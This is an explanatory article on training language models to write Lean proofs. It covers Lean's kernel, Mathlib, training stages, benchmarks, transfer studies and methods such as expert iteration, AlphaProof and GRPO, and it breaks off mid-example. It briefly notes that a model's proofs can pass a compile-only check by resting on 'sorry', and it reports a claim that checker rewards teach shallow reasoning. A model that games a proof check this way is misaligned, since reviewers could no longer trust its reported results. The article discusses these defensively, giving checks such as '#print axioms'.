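# Training Language Models on Lean and Other Formal Proof Languages: Results and Limits for Research Mathematics

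## What is Lean, and how can a language model be trained on it?

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and a program checks every step of a proof. Software like this is called a proof assistant. Leonardo de Moura launched the project in 2013 while at Microsoft Research, according to Lean's reference manual. Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Metamath are also proof assistants, each with its own language, but Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Lean is the most popular among mathematicians.

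Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write Lean much as they write Python. Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, gave two reasons for training them on it. First, advanced mathematics offers little training material, since nobody can look up the solution to a new problem. Second, its answers are mostly proofs, which a program cannot check by comparing one number with another, but which a proof assistant such as Lean can check automatically.

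There is also a looser hope, based on experience with programming, that training on Lean will improve a model's reasoning more broadly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) made Codex by training GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of Python. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of small programming problems with one try at each, while GPT-3 solved none. Many people came to believe that training on code also improved reasoning outside programming. Lean looks like the natural next thing to try, because every line of a proof is a step of reasoning. Whether it helps with research mathematics has to be tested, and the evidence is hard to follow without some idea of what a Lean proof looks like.

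### A small theorem

This one is adapted from Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the official textbook:

```
theorem sample (r s : Prop) (hr : r) (hs : s) : r ∧ s ∧ r := by
  apply And.intro hr
  exact And.intro hs hr
```

The first line, up to the `:=`, is the formal statement. It takes two propositions, r and s, a proof of r named `hr` and a proof of s named `hs`, and claims "r and s and r", which Lean groups as r and (s and r). Everything after `by` is the proof. Each of its two lines is a tactic, a command that tells Lean how to build the next piece of the argument. Before the first tactic runs, Lean shows a single goal:

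```
r s : Prop
hr : r
hs : s
⊢ r ∧ s ∧ r
```

The assumptions appear above ⊢, and the claim to prove appears after it. The rule `And.intro` combines proofs of two claims into a proof of both. The first tactic gives it `hr` as the proof of the left half, so only the right half remains as a goal, `⊢ s ∧ r`. The second tactic proves both parts of that goal, which completes the proof. With `apply And.intro` alone, Lean would have left two goals, `r` and `s ∧ r`, and the proof would have needed more lines. Yang and colleagues describe the process as a tree whose nodes are goals and whose branches are tactics. Some models write one tactic at a time and read the new goals after each, while others write the whole proof at once.

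Mistakes produce compiler errors. If the last line is deleted, Lean rejects the proof and lists the remaining goal. If `hs` and `hr` are swapped in that line, Lean reports that `hr` proves r where a proof of s is needed. Using a lemma name that does not exist produces the error "Unknown identifier", which language models often trigger because they tend to invent plausible names. These messages are text, so a model can read them and try again.

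### The kernel, sorry and Mathlib

Tactics make proofs easier to write. They assemble a proof term, a single expression that spells out the whole argument, and the kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that term. A statement in Lean is a type, like the label "integer" that other languages attach to a piece of data, and a proof is an expression of that type. The kernel therefore checks a proof by type checking, which compilers use to catch errors such as text where a number should go. According to Lean's reference manual, a faulty tactic can at worst produce a confusing error message. Independently written checkers can also recheck the proof term. This makes Lean attractive for proofs written by language models, because nobody has to trust the author.

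Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *From Solvers to Research* that the kernel's acceptance of a proof shows only that the formal statement follows from the declared axioms and libraries. It does not show that the statement captures the theorem its author had in mind, or that the result is new or important.

Lean accepts the word `sorry` as a placeholder for an unfinished proof. A file that contains it still compiles, with a warning, so a mathematician can lay out a long argument as twenty lemmas, write `sorry` under each and fill them in one by one. But anyone who counts successes by whether the code compiles may count unfinished proofs too. The placeholder rests on an axiom named `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, as *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, explains. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, including those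 it inherits from other theorems, so it reveals a `sorry` even in a distant lemma. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, advises people who review someone else's proof to run this command and accept only Lean's three usual axioms (`propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`). That is enough for work done in good faith. For other work, he recommends comparator, a stricter tool that checks the proof against a separate file containing the reviewer's own version of the main statement.

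Most Lean proofs don't start from the axioms but import Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl began in 2017. An author who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite it from the library instead of proving it again. In late 2024 Yang and colleagues reported 161,483 theorems and 82,847 definitions in Mathlib. By August 2026 Rothgang put the totals at 285,000 and 135,000, noting that software generates many of them. Every contribution must pass human review, and only 28 maintainers can accept one. A language model can learn from Mathlib's careful human proofs and cite its lemmas, though finding the right lemma's name is a good part of the work.

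### Where Lean enters the training

Training a language model takes several stages, and Lean code can enter at any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large and varied body of text. That text includes public code, so a general model has usually seen some Lean before any training aimed at Lean. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a mixture with a larger share of specialised material, such as code and mathematics. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, and notes that the mixture keeps some general text. The paper describes continued pretraining as the extreme case, with no general text. In its comparison of the two on very small models (70 and 160 million parameters), the models trained on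 the mixture did better on the target task and forgot less of the general text. Developers use mid-training to strengthen mathematics, coding and reasoning without losing other abilities, according to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

Post-training comes next, using much less data and tasks closer to the final one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. For a prover, these may be goals from Mathlib, each paired with the tactic that a person used next. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. With Lean, the reward can depend only on whether Lean accepts the proof (a checker reward), so the trainers need statements but no proofs. Both methods are fine-tuning in the broad sense, which means further training of an already trained model on narrower data or tasks.

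NanoProof, a small prover, gives an idea of how much data training can involve. *NanoProof* (2026) first trained a network on 10 billion tokens of text about mathematics and code, then fine-tuned it on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. It then ran reinforcement learning on 96,967 statements produced by autoformalisation, in which a model translates ordinary mathematical prose into a formal language. The developers also tried a mid-training phase on 64 million tokens of Lean code from GitHub, but left it out because it brought no improvement. One null result with one small network is weak evidence about mid-training. The Lean corpus is more notable for its small size, since Codex trained on 100 billion tokens, over a thousand times as many.

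Human-written Lean is scarce, and most methods for training provers are ways of working around that scarcity. Models have begun to add to the supply. Hales reports that a single Anthropic project, announced in September 2026, generated 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, about five times the length of Mathlib. It is less clear how good such code is as training material. Rothgang, speaking for the people who review it, says that AI-generated code does not yet meet Mathlib's standard.

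### Counting successes

Scores for provers usually come with a number of attempts. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Making exactly k attempts at each problem and counting would give a noisy figure, so Chen and colleagues generate a larger number of samples, n, count the c that succeed, and estimate the chance for each problem as

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

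where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no success. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a theorem and Lean accepts 2. For k = 3 there are C(10, 3) = 120 possible groups of three, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them consist entirely of failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The average over all problems is the reported score. A tempting shortcut takes the success rate of 20% and computes 1 − 0.8³, about 49%, but that formula is biased and comes out too low on average.

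For Python, pass@k can overstate how often a user ends up with a correct program. A version of Codex with extra training on single functions produced at least one correct program in 100 samples for 77.5% of the problems. But the user still has to identify the correct program, and without tests to run, choosing the sample that the model rated most probable solved only 44.5%. In Lean, the kernel can identify a correct proof of any formal statement, so pass@k is the chance that a mathematician who runs k attempts gets a proof.

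Two systems with the same k may have used very different numbers of tokens, because k counts attempts regardless of their length. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), the announcement of a model that the French company trained for Lean, reports pass@8 on 672 problems from the Putnam, a hard American undergraduate mathematics competition. The model solved 44 of them with 50,000 tokens per attempt and 587 with 4 million.

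### The jobs and the systems

In most benchmarks, a model must prove a theorem that someone has already stated in Lean. The model writes the proof after `by`, and Lean's kernel checks whether it is valid.

Translating prose into a formal statement is a different skill, and it is harder to grade. Lean can check whether the translation compiles but not whether it means the same as the original, so a person (or another model) has to compare the two. Definitions of autoformalisation vary. Hales uses the term for converting whole papers, including their proofs, while Jiang and colleagues treat it as a specification task, separate from proof search.

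Working inside a large Lean project is the task closest to ordinary programming. The model has to find the definitions that the project already uses, edit several files without breaking the others, and add lemmas in a form that other contributors can build on. Mistral AI trained Leanstral for both this and plain proving, using two reinforcement-learning settings. In one, the model received a theorem to prove or disprove and revised its answer after each round of compiler errors. In the other, it had a file system, a command line and Lean's editing tools, as a developer would. Leanstral solved every problem in miniF2F, a standard set of school and olympiad mathematics, but scored only 28.9% with one attempt per task on FLTEval, whose tasks come from real code changes in a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. Part of that gap must come from harder mathematics, but Leanstral's perfect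 score on ready-made statements did not carry over to project work.

Systems also differ in how they acquire their skill with Lean. NanoProof and Leanstral are specialised provers, trained mainly to produce formal proofs. A general model without such training can use Lean as a tool, writing code, reading the errors and revising, as it would with any other programming language. Jiang and colleagues cite Numina-Lean-Agent, which gives a general coding agent access to Lean and search tools without any prover training. Aristotle is a hybrid that drafts lemmas in ordinary mathematical language and then searches for their proofs in Lean. If a specialised prover improves after fine-tuning, the improvement can be attributed to its training on Lean. A general model's success with Lean may owe much to the error messages or to mathematical ability acquired from prose, but the Lean in its pretraining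 data makes these contributions harder to separate from the effect of training on Lean.

In this literature, "research-level" can refer to three kinds of task. The first is solving an open problem, where the difficulty lies in finding a proof, whether or not it is written in Lean. The second is formalising a recent paper, where the argument exists and must be turned into code that Lean accepts. In 2023, for example, Terence Tao and others formalised a new proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture in three weeks, before they had submitted the paper. The third is writing code for a research project, where a single task may be a routine lemma that matters only because other people's work depends on it. Rothgang describes a project on Carleson's theorem about Fourier series in which 28 contributors, many of them undergraduates or non-analysts, wrote 35,000 to 40,000 lines of Lean. Jiang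 and colleagues warn against treating these kinds of achievement as successive steps on a single scale. For example, a model could settle an open problem and still be a poor contributor to the Carleson project.

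## Does training on code or formal proofs improve mathematical reasoning?

The case that training on Python improves mathematical reasoning has turned out weaker than many people thought, and the case for Lean draws on it. In controlled experiments, training on programs has helped models with mathematics less than training on clearly written mathematics has. Hardly anyone has run the equivalent experiment for Lean. In the closest comparison so far, a model trained on Lean did slightly worse at mathematics in ordinary prose than the model it was trained from.

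### How code got the credit

After Codex, code became a standard ingredient of general models. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts its usual share of pretraining text at 10% to 30%. Models trained on a lot of code seemed to handle multi-step problems well, and a natural explanation was that a program is less ambiguous than prose and breaks a task into parts that have to fit together. This encouraged developers of mathematical models to use code too. According to *TopoAlign* (Li, Borchert and Lampouras, 2025), Llemma, Kimina and DeepSeek-Math all learned from code before their training on mathematics. DeepSeek-Math started from a programming model, DeepSeek-Coder.

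None of this isolates the effect of code, because these models were also trained on a great deal of mathematics. Zhao and colleagues cite two early studies that favoured code. Ma and colleagues found that pretraining on a mixture of code and text improved logical, scientific and legal reasoning, and Aryabumi and colleagues got their best overall results when code made up about a quarter of the corpus. But Aryabumi and colleagues counted Markdown, HTML and CSS as code. A Markdown file is often a tutorial, with a few lines of code between paragraphs of explanation, so the explanations may have contributed to the results.

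### Two controlled tests

Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the effect of programs from the effect of explanations. They sorted a corpus of 10 trillion tokens into seven domains, including one of standalone programs without comments or explanations and one of pages that mix code with prose, such as notebooks and question-and-answer threads. They then pretrained models from scratch with and without the standalone programs, keeping the mixed pages in both versions. They also kept the total number of tokens the same, so removing the programs proportionally increased the amount of data from the other domains, including mathematics.

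Without the programs, the models were much worse at programming but better at mathematics. With them, the main model scored 14.38% lower on average (this and the study's other percentages are apparently relative changes). Its score barely changed on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but was 22.64% lower on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 47.16% lower on OlympiadBench.

The same paper reports weaker effects for smaller models. A version with half as many experts (sub-networks, of which only a few process each token) averaged 36.2 with the programs and 38.5 without. A conventional model with 5 billion parameters averaged 45.1 with them and 46.6 without. On OlympiadBench, all four of the smaller models did better with the programs. So the evidence that code hurts performance on hard mathematics is shaky, though the evidence that it gives no general boost is firmer. Mathematical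 text matters far more. Removing it instead of the programs cut the average of the version with fewer experts from 36.2 to 17.7.

Because the training budget was fixed, the model without code was trained on more of everything else, including mathematics. The experiment therefore compares code with more of the other data, and does not show that training on code harms a model.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the kind of mathematical text while keeping the amount fixed. They trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary web text, then used it to select the mathematical passages that looked most like code. These tended to be worked solutions with explicit subgoals, case splits and checks. One example asks for all integers n such that n² + n + 1 divides n⁵ + n² + 1. The solution sets d = n² + n + 1, uses the fact that n³ leaves remainder 1 on division by d to reduce n⁵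 + n² + 1 to 2n² + 1, and subtracts 2d to get −2n − 1, labeling each step.

Replacing part of the mathematical text with such passages raised the average mathematics score by 17.56%. Scores rose 23.17% on MATH and 47.78% on OlympiadBench but fell 6.29% on GSM8K and about 1% in programming. The chosen passages were about five times as long as the original ones, so their thoroughness may explain part of the gain.

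The study did not test Lean, but its results are encouraging for Lean because a Lean proof looks rather like these passages, with its indentation and explicit subgoals. The conference abstract of *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* credits "formal reasoning" with the gains on hard problems, where the phrase means structured, worked mathematics.

Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported results more favorable to code in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*. In 3,331 experiments, they fine-tuned existing models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The main training sets had 120,000 instructions with answers, either in code (spread over ten programming languages), in ordinary prose, or half in each. Across 14 base models, code or the mixture gave the best result on 86% of the tasks in mathematics and code understanding, and on 64% of the language tasks. There were four options, counting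 the model with no fine-tuning, so any two of them would include the best one half the time by chance, which makes 64% a weak result and 86% a fairly strong one.

Other runs used code that the researchers had altered. Changes to its structure, such as removing all the whitespace, did more harm than changes to its meaning, such as renaming variables or shuffling comments. Pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code, except for teaching a model to write programs. Even rewriting the code in an imaginary language often did little harm, which suggests that models learn patterns of layout at least as much as logic. For mathematics, training on Java or Rust tended to help more than training on Python, though the differences between languages were small. Waheed and colleagues guess that this is because lower-level languages make more structure explicit.

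These two studies conflict less than they seem to. Waheed and colleagues compared code with general prose instructions, while Zhao and colleagues compared it with a mixture that contained more mathematics. Training on code could easily help mathematical reasoning more than training on general prose but less than training on mathematics.

### Lean-trained models tested in prose

The obvious way to test whether training on Lean improves mathematical reasoning would be to train one copy of a model on Lean proofs and another on the same amount of mathematical prose, then give both the same problems in prose. No published study appears to have done this.

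*Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether training on formal proofs improves mathematical reasoning. It compares a specialised prover, Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the mathematical model its developers started from. With suitable prompting, the prover could still answer in prose. It scored 78.7% on MATH, compared with 83.6% for the original model. On the 2024 AIME, an American contest, the prover solved 11.0% of the problems with one attempt and 40.9% with sixteen, while the original model solved 16.7% and 46.7%. The MATH result is more reliable because a year's AIME has only 30 problems.

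Liang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with a checker reward teaches a model to avoid deep reasoning, because it rewards any proof that compiles. Their data cannot establish this, because they compared two released models and did not vary the training. Another possible cause is distillation (supervised training on the outputs of a stronger model), which the word "Distill" in the prover's name suggests was used.

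*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* evaluated more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics improved little in other subjects. In models trained on mathematics alone, the gains from reinforcement learning carried over better than those from supervised fine-tuning, mainly because the model learned from its own attempts (on-policy training). Training on solutions from other sources often degraded general abilities. If Lean works the same way, a prover that learns from its own attempts should keep more of its ability to do mathematics in prose than one that imitates a larger prover. This is a guess, since the study measured transfer from mathematics to other subjects and did not involve Lean.

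*FATE* (2025), a benchmark of advanced algebra, allows another rough comparison. On its FATE-H problems, experts judged the prose reasoning of the specialised prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 correct 39% of the time, compared with 71% for DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length in prose. The two models differ in many ways besides Lean training, so the gap is only weak evidence that this training harmed the prover's reasoning.

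Specialising in proving can also weaken other skills. In *Construction-Verification* (2026), a benchmark of applied mathematics in Lean, the models most specialised in proving did worst on the applied tasks and struggled to write formal definitions from prose descriptions. Some losses are easy to reverse. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied Goedel-Prover-V2, which was built by training the general model Qwen3-32B on 1.8 million formal examples. This training raised its score on miniF2F (with 32 attempts) from 14.3% to 84.0%, but cut its accuracy at calling external tools from 89.4% to almost zero. Fine-tuning on 100 examples of searching Mathlib brought that accuracy back to 83.8% on a test unrelated to Lean, so the model had kept the ability but stopped using it. Chung and colleagues did not test prose mathematics, but Kimina may likewise have kept some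 of the ability it appeared to lose.

### Proof assistants as markers

There is better evidence that training on formally checked steps can help models find errors in prose solutions. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models solve formal problems step by step, and used the proof assistant Isabelle and the logic solver Z3 to mark each step right or wrong. They then fine-tuned two models on 40,000 of the marked steps. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B rated a correct step of a prose solution above an incorrect one 67.4% of the time, compared with 77.3% afterwards. Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 75.9% to 85.8%. The benefit for problem-solving was smaller. When the models were used to choose the best of seven solutions, average accuracy in mathematics rose by less than two points.

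In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used Lean to label the steps of prose proofs. A model wrote each proof in prose and Lean side by side, without seeing any error messages. Lean checked the formal steps, and the results became labels for the prose. After training on the labelled prose, a model with 4 billion parameters correctly judged every step in 74.7% of held-out proofs, up from 48.2%. The same model reached 60.3% when trained on human labels and 48.3% when trained to solve problems, so solving and judging seem to be fairly separate skills. The held-out proofs came from the same process as the training data, which probably exaggerates the method's benefit, and human labels worked better on ProcessBench, an outside test. The trained model never read Lean, so its improvement is not evidence about the value of Lean as training text.

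*Synthetic Proofs with Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, a 2025 workshop paper by Obozov, Diskin and colleagues, addresses proof writing more directly. The researchers generated harder problems by treating mathematical statements as points in a network and moving from a proved statement to its neighbours, partly with the help of Lean. They then trained three Qwen-2.5 models to prefer correct prose proofs to flawed ones. On miniF2F problems answered in prose, the success rate rose from 14% to 22% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and from 47% to 53% for the largest (7 billion).

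This is indirect evidence at best. Lean supplied statements and hints, but some of the problems came from language models without Lean. The models learned from prose and wrote prose. Another language model graded the results, so the training may partly have taught them to write what that grader scores highly. The trained models were compared only with the original models, and without a run on similar problems made without Lean, we can't tell whether Lean contributed anything.

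A model can also answer prose questions through a formal language without getting better at reasoning in prose. The system in *Let's Reason Formally* (2025) turns a question into a formal statement, works on it formally and extracts the answer. It scored 89.80% on 500 MATH problems. Jiang and colleagues warn against treating informal and formal benchmarks as interchangeable, since better answers in prose do not by themselves show that a model can prove theorems formally.

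### Where the comparison with Python breaks down

Running a Python program tests particular cases, and Lean checks a whole proof. To filter their problems, Obozov and colleagues had a model write short Python functions that tried each claim on random inputs. For a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + ac + bc, the function plugs in numbers and compares the two sides. A false claim with rare counterexamples could pass. A Lean proof covers every real number at once:

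```
example (a b c : ℝ) : a*b + a*c + b*c ≤ a^2 + b^2 + c^2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b), sq_nonneg (a - c), sq_nonneg (b - c)]
```

This makes Lean a much better source of rewards, but it doesn't make the proof more informative to read. The second line states that three squares are non-negative and leaves the rest to `nlinarith`, an automatic tactic. A textbook would add the squares and show that their sum is twice the difference between the two sides. If visible intermediate steps are what helped in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a proof like this omits the steps that make such text useful.

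Provers can rely heavily on such tactics. Liang and colleagues looked at three attempts by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for all functions on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, planned a proof using the identity f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) − f(0), which forces f to be linear. The prover instead substituted dozens of values into the equation and passed the results to automatic tactics. Three attempts at one problem don't establish a general pattern, but they show how a model could improve at Lean without getting better at finding ideas.

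Lean proofs also depend on Mathlib far more than most programs depend on any one library. Mathlib keeps changing, and a proof that compiles with one version may fail with the next because someone has renamed a lemma. Much of what a prover learns is therefore about the library and its tactics. In about 35% of the failed proofs in the unfiltered pool of Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, the first error was in Lean technique, such as a rewrite in the wrong direction or a tactic that could not do what the step required. When another model reviewed a sample of those steps in prose, it judged most of them mathematically sound.

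Lean text is also scarce. NanoProof's 64 million tokens of Lean would make up about six in every million tokens of a corpus the size of the one Zhao and colleagues used, too few to repeat their experiment with Lean in place of code. Mathematical prose is much easier to find. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) contrasts the shortage of formal statements and proofs with Numina, a collection of 860,000 problems and answers in ordinary language.

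Li and colleagues tried to make up for the shortage with Python code. Their method, TopoAlign, takes a program apart and rearranges it to resemble formal mathematics. A summary of what the main function does represents the informal theorem, the main function represents the formal statement, and the smaller functions it calls represent the lemmas. The model receives the summary and the smaller functions and has to write the main function, a task meant to imitate autoformalisation. After filtering, the researchers had 324.5 million tokens of such code, five times the size of NanoProof's Lean corpus.

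For the main experiment, they used only about 4,000 of these examples, mixed with 4,000 formal statements in Lean. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters: DeepSeek-Math and Herald, which already specialised in autoformalisation. They compared training on the mixture with training on equal numbers of Lean statements alone and ordinary Python alone. The scores below are the percentage of problems for which at least one of ten translations was provably equivalent to the reference statement. ProofNet is a set of textbook theorems.

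| Model and test | No extra training | Lean statements only | Ordinary Python only | Lean and rearranged Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, miniF2F | 0 | 21.8 | 26.8 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math, ProofNet | 0 | 12.6 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| Herald, miniF2F | 42.0 | 40.4 | 34.4 | 42.9 |
| Herald, ProofNet | 20.3 | 19.8 | 9.4 | 16.8 |

The paper's headline gain for DeepSeek-Math, an average of 17.77 points over four test sets, is measured from a baseline of zero. Compared with training on Lean statements alone, the gain is about 4 points. The zero baseline is misleading because training on ordinary Python raised the miniF2F score to 26.8. Python cannot have taught the model Lean syntax, so the model presumably knew some already and mainly needed practice in giving a usable answer. Herald's average changed by only 0.12 points, and its ProofNet score fell. Rearranged code seems to be a modest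 substitute for Lean when a model has had little practice, and of little use afterwards.

Many of the remaining errors involved types. For example, when the model was asked to state that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n, it declared n as an integer, while the reference used a natural number. Python rarely requires type declarations, so Li and colleagues suggest trying Java or C++, which do require them.

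## How are models trained to write Lean proofs?

Because people have written so little Lean, a modern prover learns mostly from its own proofs and those of other models. The usual method is a loop called expert iteration. Developers start with a model trained on some Lean, typically proofs from Mathlib, and give it a large collection of formal statements, most of them translated from problems written in ordinary language. The model attempts each statement several times, and Lean checks the attempts. The developers then train the model on the accepted proofs and have it retry the statements it could not prove. After the initial training, the loop needs new statements but no human proofs.

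Many developers also train their provers with reinforcement learning, rewarding proofs that the checker accepts. Expert iteration trains the model only to imitate its successful proofs, while reinforcement learning also makes failed attempts less likely. Training methods since 2020 differ mainly in where the theorem statements come from and what developers do when a theorem is too hard for the model to prove.

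### GPT-f and the first curriculum

The approach grew out of GPT-f, which Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever built at OpenAI in 2020 for the proof assistant Metamath. A language model proposed proof steps, a search program assembled them, and Metamath's verifier checked the result. Jiang and colleagues note that Metamath's main library accepted 23 GPT-f proofs shorter than the existing ones. Researchers then moved to Lean, where tactics make proofs about ten times shorter.

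A tactic proof is a compressed version of the proof term that the kernel checks, so training on tactics alone leaves a lot of information unused. In early work, adding training examples extracted from Mathlib's proof terms raised the success rate on held-out Mathlib theorems from 32% to 48%, according to the history in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

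Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) applied expert iteration to writing Lean proofs in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*. A chess program can improve by playing against itself because its opponent is always about as strong as it is. A prover has no opponent, and it fails if a theorem is too hard. To make up for this, they gave the model statements of varied difficulty, without proofs, so that it could prove the easier ones, train on those proofs, and then attempt harder ones.

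Their model had 774 million parameters. It proposed tactics for a given goal and estimated how long a proof of that goal would be, which guided the search. In each round, it ran one search on each of about 25,000 Mathlib theorems. The researchers then fine-tuned the starting model afresh on Mathlib's own proofs plus everything the searches had found so far. After eight rounds, its success rate on held-out Mathlib theorems had risen from 56.3% to 62.6% with one search per theorem. By then, the model had generated over 90% of its own training data, and the average length of its proofs had fallen from 4.8 tactics to 4.0.

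A direct test of the curriculum used 5,600 inequalities, generated by composing known ones such as Cauchy–Schwarz at seven levels of depth. The model started with proofs of only 100 easy examples. With retraining between rounds of search, it eventually proved 6 of the 800 deepest inequalities. Without retraining, it proved none, even after the same number of rounds. The model had not been given any proofs at that depth, so it must have learned to prove those six from easier inequalities.

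Results were weaker on contest problems. The model proved 100 of the 327 exercises that the team had formalised by hand, which the team took as a sign that the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty. The models also rarely chained more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning.

### Statements by the million

Nobody can formalise millions of exercises by hand, so later teams trained models to do it. *Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gathered 1.52 million formal statements from public datasets, translated olympiad problems and problems invented by a language model. Only 220,000 of these had verified proofs with explanatory comments. *Spark-Prover-X1* (Zhou, Lei and colleagues, 2025) produced more than 4 million statements, and existing provers could prove about half of them.

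An unproved statement may be hard, or it may be false because it was translated incorrectly. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) had people check a sample of unsolved problems from an earlier dataset and found that over 80% were incorrectly formalised. Attempts to prove these are mostly wasted. One remedy is to let the prover attempt the negation as well. If it proves the negation, the developers gain a valid training example and learn that the original statement was false.

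Zhou and colleagues also got more training data out of proofs they already had. They showed a language model a goal and a tactic and asked it to work out, in prose, what the next goal would be. Lean can compute the correct next goal, so they kept only the reasoning that reached it. They used these examples for continued pretraining, before expert iteration and a final round of reinforcement learning.

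Provers are also trained on each other's proofs. Lin and colleagues first trained Goedel-Prover-V2 on proofs written by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and Zhou and colleagues used proofs from both. A new prover's score therefore depends partly on the computation used for earlier provers, not only on the new training recipe.

### AlphaProof and practice on variants

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the training of AlphaProof, which used the learning method of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. First, a fine-tuned Gemini model translated about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then spent weeks trying to prove or disprove formal statements, and each verified proof strengthened the language model that guided the next search.

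*NanoProof* mostly follows AlphaProof's method and describes the search in detail. The position in the "game" is the list of open goals, and a move is a tactic. The model proposes several tactics, Lean runs them immediately, and the search drops any that produce an error. Monte Carlo tree search then explores the remaining goals, returning more often to branches that look promising. Unlike a chess player, who must commit to a move before the opponent replies, a prover can always return to an earlier position, so it needs only one search per theorem.

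A component called the matchmaker chooses which theorems the prover practises on. Once the prover has attempted a theorem a few times, the matchmaker lowers that theorem's priority if the prover has proved it several times in a row or has never proved it. Most of the practice then goes to theorems that the prover can prove only some of the time.

During the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof kept training while it worked on a problem. It generated variations of the problem and trained on its proofs of them until it could solve the original. Rute (2024), in a post on the Lean community's forum, relayed examples of these variations from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli: the same claim for even numbers, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some bound.

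This takes a lot of compute. Some of the olympiad problems took up to three days. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) put AlphaProof's compute use on a set of Putnam problems at roughly 500 TPU-days per problem (a TPU is a Google AI chip). A mathematician might accept using that much compute on one important open problem, but somebody would still have to find variants that are both easier and relevant.

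### What the model learns from a group of attempts

Several recent provers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at the same theorem, and each attempt i gets a reward r_i, which is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if not. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each attempt:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

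Suppose Lean accepts one proof out of eight. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. The successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65, and each failure has (0 − 0.125)/0.331, or about −0.38. Other results give:

| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
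| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When few attempts at a theorem succeed, training strongly reinforces the ones that do. But if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that theorem. An attempt that was one lemma short of a proof gets the same reward as gibberish. Penalising failures doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues give failed proofs a negative reward, but subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change exactly. Lin and colleagues leave out the normalisation, but a group with no successes still gives the model no direction in which to improve.

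Expert iteration has the same limitation, because a theorem without an accepted proof adds nothing to the training set. A prover can get better at such a theorem only by training on others. Developers therefore usually remove theorems the model has little chance of proving, along with trivial ones. Goedel-Prover-V2's reinforcement learning used only problems that the model solved in at least one attempt but in no more than 75% of attempts.

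Splitting a theorem into parts can restore the training signal. Suppose a proof needs three lemmas, and the model has a one in ten chance of proving each. If those chances are independent, it proves the whole theorem one time in a thousand, and a group of 32 attempts contains a success only about 3% of the time. If each lemma is posed as a separate theorem, a group of 32 attempts at one lemma contains a success about 97% of the time, so the model can learn from almost every group.

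### Subgoals and graded problems

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 uses this idea. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, first had DeepSeek-V3, a general model, plan each proof in prose and write the plan as a Lean skeleton. For the claim that 8 divides n² − 1 whenever n is odd, a skeleton might look like this:

```
theorem odd_sq (n : ℤ) (h : n % 2 = 1) : 8 ∣ n^2 - 1 := by
  have h1 : ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1 := by sorry
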